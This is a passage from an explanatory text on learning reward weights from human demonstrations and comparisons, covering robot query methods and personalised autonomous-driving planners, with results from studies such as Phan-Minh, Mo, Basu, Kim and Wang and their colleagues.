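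The advantage came from the edits, since a Gaussian without them did worse than the standard method. Editing only the irrelevant features helped, but less than making all the edits. The robot also learned faster with the edited belief than with a method that chose questions about the poorly taught features but kept the original belief, so choosing better questions is not enough to make up for a wrong starting belief.

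### Directing the person's attention

The robot can also tell the person that it is "uncertain about how to handle" a poorly taught feature and ask them to focus on it. The formula for the person's answer then sets β to zero for every other feature, so the answer changes the robot's belief only about that one.

This works only if people do as the robot asks. Suppose path X is 1 unit further from the person than path Y but 2 units closer to the laptop, and both distances have a true weight of 0.6. Someone who considers only the distance from the person prefers X, but someone who considers both distances prefers Y, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.6. The robot would take a preference for Y as evidence that the person wants the cup closer to them.

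Twelve people answered ten questions about each of two poorly taught features, with and without the edited belief and with and without explanations. The edits and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and together they helped more than their separate effects would predict (p = 0.002). Participants found questions with explanations easier to answer (p = 0.002) and their purpose clearer (p = 0.026), and they reported a lower workload. But they did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their overall rankings showed no significant preference. One participant "liked balancing" the features, which the explanations discouraged.

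The study supports the method under favourable conditions. The initial demonstrations came from a simulated person, the robot always had the correct diagnosis, and the researchers told participants which four objectives to pursue.

Participants also rated comparisons as much less physically demanding than the demonstrations in the earlier study, with averages of 3.8 and 31.7 out of 100. Overall workload averaged 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, but the difference was not significant. The ratings came from two separate groups of 12 people, so they can only be compared roughly.

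### Wrong diagnoses and explanations that stop helping

In simulation, the robot sometimes classified a well-taught feature as poorly taught. It then discarded a useful estimate and started with a worse reward, which improved once answers to its questions had replaced the lost information. Classifying a poorly taught feature as well taught may be harder to correct, because the robot would keep a wrong estimate and be unlikely to ask about it. The robot does not revise its diagnosis as answers arrive.

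Errors in the language model's filter could also persist. Normally, enough answers can correct a belief that the apple is irrelevant. With explanations, the formula ignores the apple in every answer, so no answer can correct the mistake directly.

Simulations with one poorly taught feature revealed another weakness of explanations. The learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse. The answers kept increasing the weight on the poorly taught feature, and because w can have a length of at most 1, the other weights had to shrink. In the table's example, once the weight on distance from the person reaches 0.9, the laptop weight can be at most √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44, below its correct value of 0.6. The answers contain no information about how to balance the two features. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation to more features as the robot learns, but they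 have not tested when to do this or whether changing the instructions would confuse people.

In simulation, learning with explanations without an edited belief levelled off below the standard method, but in the user study these explanations significantly improved the reward after ten questions. The results may differ because simulated users weigh all the features consistently without help, which real people may find difficult.

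The three-way split can also classify only the features on the list, so it has no category for missing ones. It doesn't check whether a feature measures the right thing either. Merker and colleagues ran their method on a physical arm that carried a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. After ten questions, the edited belief produced paths that avoided both. When the distance from the cat had been poorly taught, the arm carried the knife much closer to the cat under the standard method. But the stove feature measured the distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the edge of the stove and still score well.

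## Reward weights in vehicle control

The driver in the merging example has two weights, for progress and comfort, but a planner for a real vehicle needs more features, as well as limits that no weight can override. Three systems combine weighted features with such limits. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a learned planner to drive a car in Las Vegas. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, simulated a motorway car that adapts to its passenger. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* covers pairs of single-seat vehicles that travel side by side through a building so that their passengers can talk.

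The table's rows on progress and acceleration come from the motorway car, the row on lane position from the paired vehicles, and the other two from the Las Vegas car. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and time to collision is the number of seconds until two road users would touch if they moved as predicted.

| Quantity | Feature in the learned reward | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Squared shortfall from 25 m/s | Speed between 0 and 25 m/s |
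| Acceleration | Squared acceleration, forwards and sideways | 2.2 m/s² forwards or sideways, 4.0 m/s² when braking |
| Jerk | Highest jerk in the trajectory | Only what the trajectory generator allows |
| Lane position | Distance from the vehicle's own lane | The whole body must stay clear of walls |
| Distance to others | Time to collision at several moments | No trajectory that could leave the car without a safe continuation |

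The same quantity can be both weighted in the reward and subject to a fixed limit. For example, the weights determine whether a passenger feels 0.5 or 1.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration in a bend, but the planner rejects anything above 2.2 m/s².

Collisions need a fixed limit partly because demonstrations cannot determine how heavily to penalize them. Competent drivers do not crash in their demonstrations, and any sufficiently large penalty explains that equally well. A finite weight also cannot give avoiding a crash strict priority over speed. Finally, a crash harms people outside the car, whose preferences are not in the passenger's weights.

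### Fitting a car to a driver

*Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard, 2015) is an early example of fitting reward weights to an individual's driving style. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng had acted out their five styles in a simulation, whereas Kuderer and colleagues used data from real drivers. A person drove the car, and IRL found the weights that best fitted that drive, so nobody had to tune accelerations and following distances manually.

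Menner, Berntorp and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Learning for Human-Adaptive Motion Planning*, kept a conventional planner, with its guarantees against collisions, and learned how each driver preferred to drive within its limits. From four people in a driving simulator, they estimated how hard each person accelerated and cornered and what following distance they kept. They modelled this distance as a minimum plus a number of seconds multiplied by the speed. With a minimum of 5 metres and a time of 1.5 seconds, for example, the following distance is 35 metres at 20 metres per second.

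Phan-Minh and colleagues applied IRL to driving in dense city traffic. Hand-written code generates 50 to 150 trajectories along the route, from hard braking to moderate acceleration. A safety filter discards any trajectory whose first part could leave the car unable to avoid a collision. A neural network scores the rest, and the car follows the one with the best score.

The network learned from about 556 hours of skilled driving. As in maximum-entropy IRL, training maximises the probability of the driver's actual trajectory among the candidates. But it also multiplies each case by (1 − P)², where P is the probability the network already gives that trajectory, so a case with P = 0.1 gets 81 times the multiplier of a case with P = 0.9. The multiplier matters because about 90% of the recordings show straight driving, much of it easy to predict.

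The final score is still a weighted sum of feature scores, but a network computes each feature score and takes the other features into account. The weights therefore no longer show how much of one feature makes up for a change in another. The model has about 88,700 trainable parameters.

The researchers tested the planner with one feature removed at a time. Without time to collision, the collision measure rose from 0.001 to 0.055. Without a feature that links the planned motion to the past second of driving, comfort fell from 0.84 to 0.70. The other cars in these tests replayed their recorded paths and could not react, so the results understate how safe the planner would be on a road. The car then drove itself on the Las Vegas Strip, where it dealt with cut-ins, sudden braking ahead and hotel pick-up zones. It had a single driving style for everybody, which mostly concerned speed and following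 distance because the researchers had removed lane changes from the data.

### Two vehicles side by side

The paired indoor vehicles also choose from sampled candidates, but their reward is an ordinary weighted sum. Most of the features measure how far a motion departs from a preferred value, such as a separation of about 1.4 metres. If dᵢ is the vector of these departures for candidate i, each scaled to a comparable size, the probability that a driver chooses it is

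P(i | w) = exp(−w·dᵢ) / Σ exp(−w·dⱼ).

The researchers require every weight to be zero or more, because a negative weight would reward a vehicle for straying from the preferred value. They reverse the sign of the progress term, so more progress is always better.

Ten pairs of people drove for 409 minutes while they talked. The fit used 900 samples, each with the three seconds of driving that followed. A quarter of the samples came from slow driving, because otherwise the data would have contained almost no evidence about how bad it is to stand still.

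To test whether the weights applied to new people, the researchers refitted them ten times, leaving out one pair of drivers each time. On average, the refitted weights ranked the left-out drivers' choices above about 90% of the candidates. On the full data, the fitted weights gave a typical choice a probability of 3.5%, compared with 2.3% for equal weights and 0.8% for guessing. On the logarithmic scale used for fitting, equal weights achieved about 70% of the fitted weights' improvement over guessing, so most of the predictive power came from the choice of features and preferred values.

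Fitting the weights to single moments cannot reveal problems that build up over a whole run, such as the vehicles swapping sides. The researchers therefore changed several weights after the fit, so the planner's weights only partly reflect what the drivers wanted.

In simulation, the planner kept the passengers in a good position for conversation more of the time than the drivers did. In a clear corridor, it did so 81% and 92% of the time, depending on direction, compared with 53% and 56% for the drivers. Among cones, it did so 61% and 69% of the time, compared with 34% and 36%. The drivers had alternated between two formations, a close diagonal about 0.65 metres apart sideways and a wide one about 1.41 metres apart. The planner had only one preferred separation and settled at about 1.16 metres, between the drivers' two.

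No vehicle touched a wall or a cone in the 48 final runs. A vehicle could carry out a motion only if the first half second was clear and it could still brake afterwards without contact. These rules also needed debugging. One check selected obstacles by their distance from the vehicle's centre and reported free space for a vehicle already inside a wall. In another version, obstacle data reached the planner seconds late, and the vehicles drove into cones missing from the planner's data.

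### Whose driving should the car copy?

A car that learns perfectly from its owner's driving may still drive in a way its owner dislikes. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) asked 15 students to drive a 9.6-mile simulated track. In a later session, the students rode as passengers through four test tasks from the track, driven in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. Nobody told them that one of the styles was their own.

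The students typically preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. They also tended to think their favorite style was the one closest to their own, but the style they thought was theirs correlated little with their actual style. If such a passenger asks a car to "drive like me", the style they have in mind is a better guide to what they want than a recording of their driving.

The study was small, 12 of the 15 participants were between 18 and 24, and a projection screen cannot reproduce the feel of a hard stop. A larger survey had similar results. Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021) covers research at Florida Atlantic University in which most of the 352 participants wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving. The survey relied on participants' descriptions of how they drove, and Basu and colleagues' results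 suggest that people judge their own driving poorly. If participants drive more aggressively than they think, the gap between how they drive and how they want the car to drive is larger than the survey implies.

The gap may vary. *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Sajednia, Akash and colleagues) reports that the preferred style depends on the situation and on how much the person trusts the car. Some of the demand for caution may therefore fade as passengers get used to being driven.

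When people want to be driven differently from how they drive, their demonstrations give IRL evidence about the wrong weights. Suppose someone has weights w1 = (0.8, 0.2) on progress and comfort when driving, but w3 = (0.2, 0.8) as a passenger. A car that learns from their driving will merge briskly, which has a reward of −1.0 under w3, while waiting has a reward of 0. More recordings of their driving only increase the car's confidence in w1. Lowering the rationality coefficient β reduces that confidence but provides no evidence for w3.

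Basu and colleagues found that preferences depended on the driving situation, so a fixed shift of the learned weights towards comfort that suits motorway merging may be wrong for a left turn in town. Letting people compare rides as passengers is safer. Demonstrations can still provide the starting belief about the weights, as long as it is broad enough for the passengers' answers to overturn it.

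### Learning from how a passenger feels

Mo and colleagues use comparisons of this kind without asking the passenger any questions. Their car is meant to measure the passenger's emotions during each trip, for example with a camera, and to treat the trip with the higher average score as the preferred one. At each step, its controller minimises the total over the next ten seconds of

0.5 × (w₁ × slowness + w₂ × sickness + w₃ × acceleration) + 0.5 × collision risk.

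The car learns the three weights inside the brackets, which are positive and sum to one. The weight on collision risk stays at 0.5. The costs work as follows:

- Slowness is ((25 − v)/25)² at a speed of v metres per second, so it is 0.04 at 20 and 0.16 at 15.
- Acceleration is half the sum of the squared forward and sideways accelerations, each as a share of its limit.
- Collision risk is (1 − T/5)² when the time to collision T is below five seconds, and zero otherwise.
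- Sickness depends on a scale M from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (vomiting). The cost is only about 0.02 at M = 0.75 but rises steeply to about 0.78 at M = 1, where discomfort becomes noticeable.

Motion sickness accumulates, so a bend that is harmless at the start of a trip may be unpleasant after minutes of swaying. The controller therefore runs a model of the passenger that adds up the conflict between the motion they feel and the motion they see. The model also accounts for whether they are looking inside the car, looking out or closing their eyes. The controller replans the next 40 steps every quarter of a second.

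The car updates its belief about the weights after every eight one-minute trips. It chooses up to eight pairs of trips, labels the winner of each pair and applies the Boltzmann model. Four Markov chains then draw samples from the belief, and the average of the samples becomes the new w. The spread of the belief affects which pairs the car compares, but not how cautiously it drives.

The car uses volume removal to choose pairs of trips for comparison, a method that gives its highest score to two identical trips. Mo and colleagues exclude only pairs whose features differ by less than 10⁻⁸, so some comparisons may have given the car very little information.

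They tested the system with three simulated passengers on a three-lane motorway with 18 other vehicles. Alice's emotion score is the car's speed. Bob's score also rises with speed, but falls with acceleration and sickness. Zoey's score rises with speed until her sickness reaches M = 1, when it drops below −1,000. They tested each passenger with low, medium and high susceptibility to motion sickness, which made nine scenarios with 256 learning trips each. The table compares the average emotion score on four test trips under equal weights and under the learned ones. The passengers' scores are on different scales.

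| Passenger | Susceptibility | Learned weights (speed, sickness, acceleration) | Score with equal weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Low | 0.87, 0.10, 0.04 | 17.34 | 18.82 |
| Alice | Medium | 0.98, 0.00, 0.01 | 19.82 | 20.07 |
| Alice | High | 0.97, 0.00, 0.02 | 17.94 | 19.84 |
| Bob | Low | 0.14, 0.81, 0.06 | 15.43 | 15.49 |
| Bob | Medium | 0.20, 0.65, 0.15 | 15.85 | 15.10 |
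| Bob | High | 0.55, 0.03, 0.42 | 13.78 | 14.09 |
| Zoey | Low | 0.87, 0.09, 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Zoey | Medium | 0.82, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Zoey | High | 0.61, 0.06, 0.33 | 0.75 | −33.25 |

The score improved in seven of the nine scenarios. This is only modest evidence of a real improvement, because nine coin tosses would produce seven or more heads 9% of the time. With Alice at low and medium susceptibility, only one of the four test trips improved, though by enough to raise the average. Bob's score at medium susceptibility fell because one trip became much worse.

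The weights also poorly reflect what the passengers care about. Bob loses four points for every unit of sickness in all three scenarios, but the learned weight on sickness is 0.81 when his susceptibility is low and 0.03 when it is high. Acceleration causes sickness, so the two features tend to rise together, and different weights can fit the same comparisons. Mo and colleagues repeated the experiment without the acceleration feature and again without the sickness feature. Each reduced version scored best in four scenarios, and the full version scored best in only one.

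### The passenger with a threshold

Zoey's score of −33.25 is due to one of her four test trips. Her sickness peaked at 1.079 on that trip and stayed at or above 1 for 7.75 seconds, which gave the trip an average of −135. Her sickness stayed below 0.87 on the other three trips.

The learned weights explain why the controller let this happen. Going from no symptoms to M = 1 adds 0.059 × 0.775 ≈ 0.046 to the cost. Driving at 21 metres per second instead of 17 reduces the cost by 0.610 × 0.077 ≈ 0.047, which is enough to offset making Zoey sick. In Zoey's own score, the extra speed adds 0.16 and the sickness subtracts about 1,000.

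Part of the problem is that the comparisons record that a trip was worse but not that it was a thousand times worse. The learner also seems to have attributed some of the harm from sickness to acceleration. When acceleration was not a feature, none of Zoey's 12 test trips crossed the threshold. The steep sickness cost can therefore approximate her preference if the learner gives it a large enough weight.

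A fixed limit of M < 1 would represent Zoey better, but Mo and colleagues note that their method does not impose one. With a real person, the car would need the right threshold and an accurate estimate of their sickness. The simulation avoids these problems by giving the controller each passenger's susceptibility, a rule for where they look and an exact emotion score. A real passenger may also look unhappy because of a phone call, and the car would wrongly treat this as a response to its driving.

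### How fixed is a fixed collision weight?

The level of risk can change even when the collision weight is fixed at 0.5 rather than learned, because the weight on speed can still grow. With equal weights, driving at 20 metres per second instead of 15 saves 0.12 / 3 = 0.04 per step, enough to offset the collision cost at a time to collision of 4.0 seconds. With the weights learned for Alice at medium susceptibility, the saving is 0.118, enough to offset the collision cost at 3.3 seconds. A passenger who likes speed therefore gets a smaller safety margin.

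A separate safety supervisor is meant to catch dangerous cases. It checks whether the next 1.5 seconds of the plan would take the car off the road or too close to another vehicle. If so, it replaces the plan with the safe command that changes the car's speed and heading least. If it finds no safe command, it picks the command that delays the predicted violation longest.

The supervisor intervened in 1.621% of control steps during learning. In the final tests, the rate varied by passenger, from 0.6% for Bob to 4.3% for Alice, both at high susceptibility. A designer could monitor this rate, since a rise would show that the learned weights were pushing the car against its limits.

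The full system had no collisions, but the learning trips total only about 38 hours of driving. A car that crashed on average once every 13 hours would have about a 5% chance of completing them without a collision. The version without the acceleration feature had one collision in the same number of learning trips, with the same supervisor and collision weight.

The car exceeded its other fixed limits, those on its motion, on 106 control steps. Its sideways acceleration once reached 11.7 m/s², when the limit was 2.2. Ordinary road tyres cannot provide that much grip, so a real car would have skidded. Most of these cases occurred when the optimiser found no solution and a simple backup command took over, and the rest when the supervisor intervened. Neither the backup command nor the supervisor had to respect the planner's limits. Mo and colleagues say that both must do so before anyone puts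 the system in a physical car.

This means that a fixed limit has to apply to every command the car can carry out, including those from its backup systems, not that the car should learn how much a passenger minds collisions.

### Putting the safety margin into the belief

A softer approach is to make unsafe behaviour improbable during inference. *Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) infers the parameters of a steering controller instead of reward weights. One set of parameters describes where in the lane the driver wants to be in a bend, and the other describes how far ahead the controller aims at each speed. Aiming at a closer point makes the controller correct the car's position more quickly. A computer can test any candidate set of parameters by simulating the drive, without first solving a planning problem.

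Kim and colleagues multiply the usual posterior by exp(−225 J). For each bend, J is zero if the car stays at least 0.25 metres from the lane edge. Otherwise, J grows with the square of the shortfall, measured as a fraction of 0.25 metres. A clearance of 0.24 metres in one bend multiplies a candidate's probability by 0.70, and a clearance of 0.20 metres multiplies it by about 0.0001.

Two drivers were recorded in a simulator. At 70 kilometres per hour, the inferred aiming distance was 21 metres for the first driver and 10 metres for the second, a difference well beyond the uncertainty in either estimate. In one fast bend, the safety penalty raised the first driver's clearance from 0.22 to 0.27 metres but hardly changed how well the controller matched the recordings.

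The final controller uses averages over the belief, so the penalty has an effect even when the best-fitting controller is already safe enough. In one bend where this was the case, 17% of the candidates drawn from the belief came too close to the edge. The penalty made those candidates less probable and increased the final clearance by 3 centimetres. The penalty can add a larger margin when the inference is less certain.

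If a driver consistently cuts corners, more recordings of the same bends narrow the belief and reduce the penalty's influence. Kim and colleagues guard against the worst cases by excluding demonstrations that break their safety limits, but the penalty is still not a hard limit.

They then tested the controllers in a hardware-in-the-loop setup, with a real steering wheel and control computer but a simulated car and road. In three new bends, the personal controllers matched the drivers' paths more closely than a standard one, with errors 4% to 43% smaller. The clearance never fell below 0.45 metres. This is good evidence that the controllers work despite delays in real hardware, but neither driver evaluated the experience of riding with them.

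### Weights from a language model

In an end-to-end driving system, one neural network turns camera images into steering and speed, so no separate planner uses the reward weights, but they can still shape the network during training. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model such as GPT-5 a driving scene and an instruction such as "I'm in a rush". The model proposes weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, along with a preferred speed, limits on acceleration and steering, and a minimum time to collision. Human experts review these proposals before they are used to train the network by reinforcement learning. Unlike QuickLAP, which changes the reward weights during a drive, *Drive My Way* uses them only in training, and the trained network then responds to the passenger's words.

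The minimum time to collision is lower for aggressive instructions, so the instruction changes what counts as safe as well as how much safety matters. Wang and colleagues also trained a version that used fixed weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 but kept the style-dependent thresholds. The table shows results in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a route ended at the first collision. Higher values are better.

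| Weights in training | Instruction | Routes completed successfully | Efficiency | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Aggressive | 71.0% | 253 | 15.9 |
| Fixed | Conservative | 71.1% | 247 | 21.9 |
| Adapted to the instruction | Aggressive | 67.4% | 282 | 21.6 |
| Adapted to the instruction | Conservative | 71.6% | 237 | 34.6 |

Adapting the weights to the instruction made the driving styles much easier to tell apart, but the car completed fewer routes under aggressive instructions. With fixed weights, the instruction made almost no difference to the success rate in this test, even though the thresholds still varied. This supports fixing the weight on safety and letting the passenger's instructions adjust the balance between efficiency and comfort, though Wang and colleagues did not test this combination.

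### Copying a style without weights

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Like Yourself*, describe a person's driving with ten numbers instead of preference weights. They chose these numbers because they vary most between drivers. A neural network learns to compute them from a trajectory, and the driving system then adjusts its last layers until the numbers for its driving match the person's. The method resembles feature matching, but it produces no trade-offs that could guide the car when the person's usual numbers no longer suit the traffic.

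The data come from 50 people who drove four simulated routes several times each. On a similarity score with a maximum of 1, two drives by the same person averaged 0.94 and two drives by different people averaged 0.68. Personalisation raised the car's similarity to its driver from 0.665 to 0.680. The improvement was statistically significant, but the personalised car was still only about as similar to its driver as another person was.

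In a separate comparison, the method scored 0.71, ahead of comparison-based learning at 0.68 and IRL at 0.66. The score measures the same kind of style numbers that the method trains on, which gives it an advantage over methods trained for a different objective.

Both projects also asked people to judge the results. For *Drive My Way*, ten evaluators compared simulated drives with recordings of the driver the system was imitating. The average similarity ratings for four drivers ranged from 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10. A policy that took a vector of speed and comfort weights as input scored between 3.5 and 6.2. In Dong and colleagues' study, 50 participants chose between the personalised system and the original. The personalised system was preferred by 76% on one test route and 72% on the other.

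These results show that people can recognise a copied style and may prefer it to a generic one. But Basu and colleagues' participants could also choose a calmer style than their own, and they tended to prefer it. Neither of the newer studies offered a calmer version of the driver's style, so they do not show that passengers want an exact copy.
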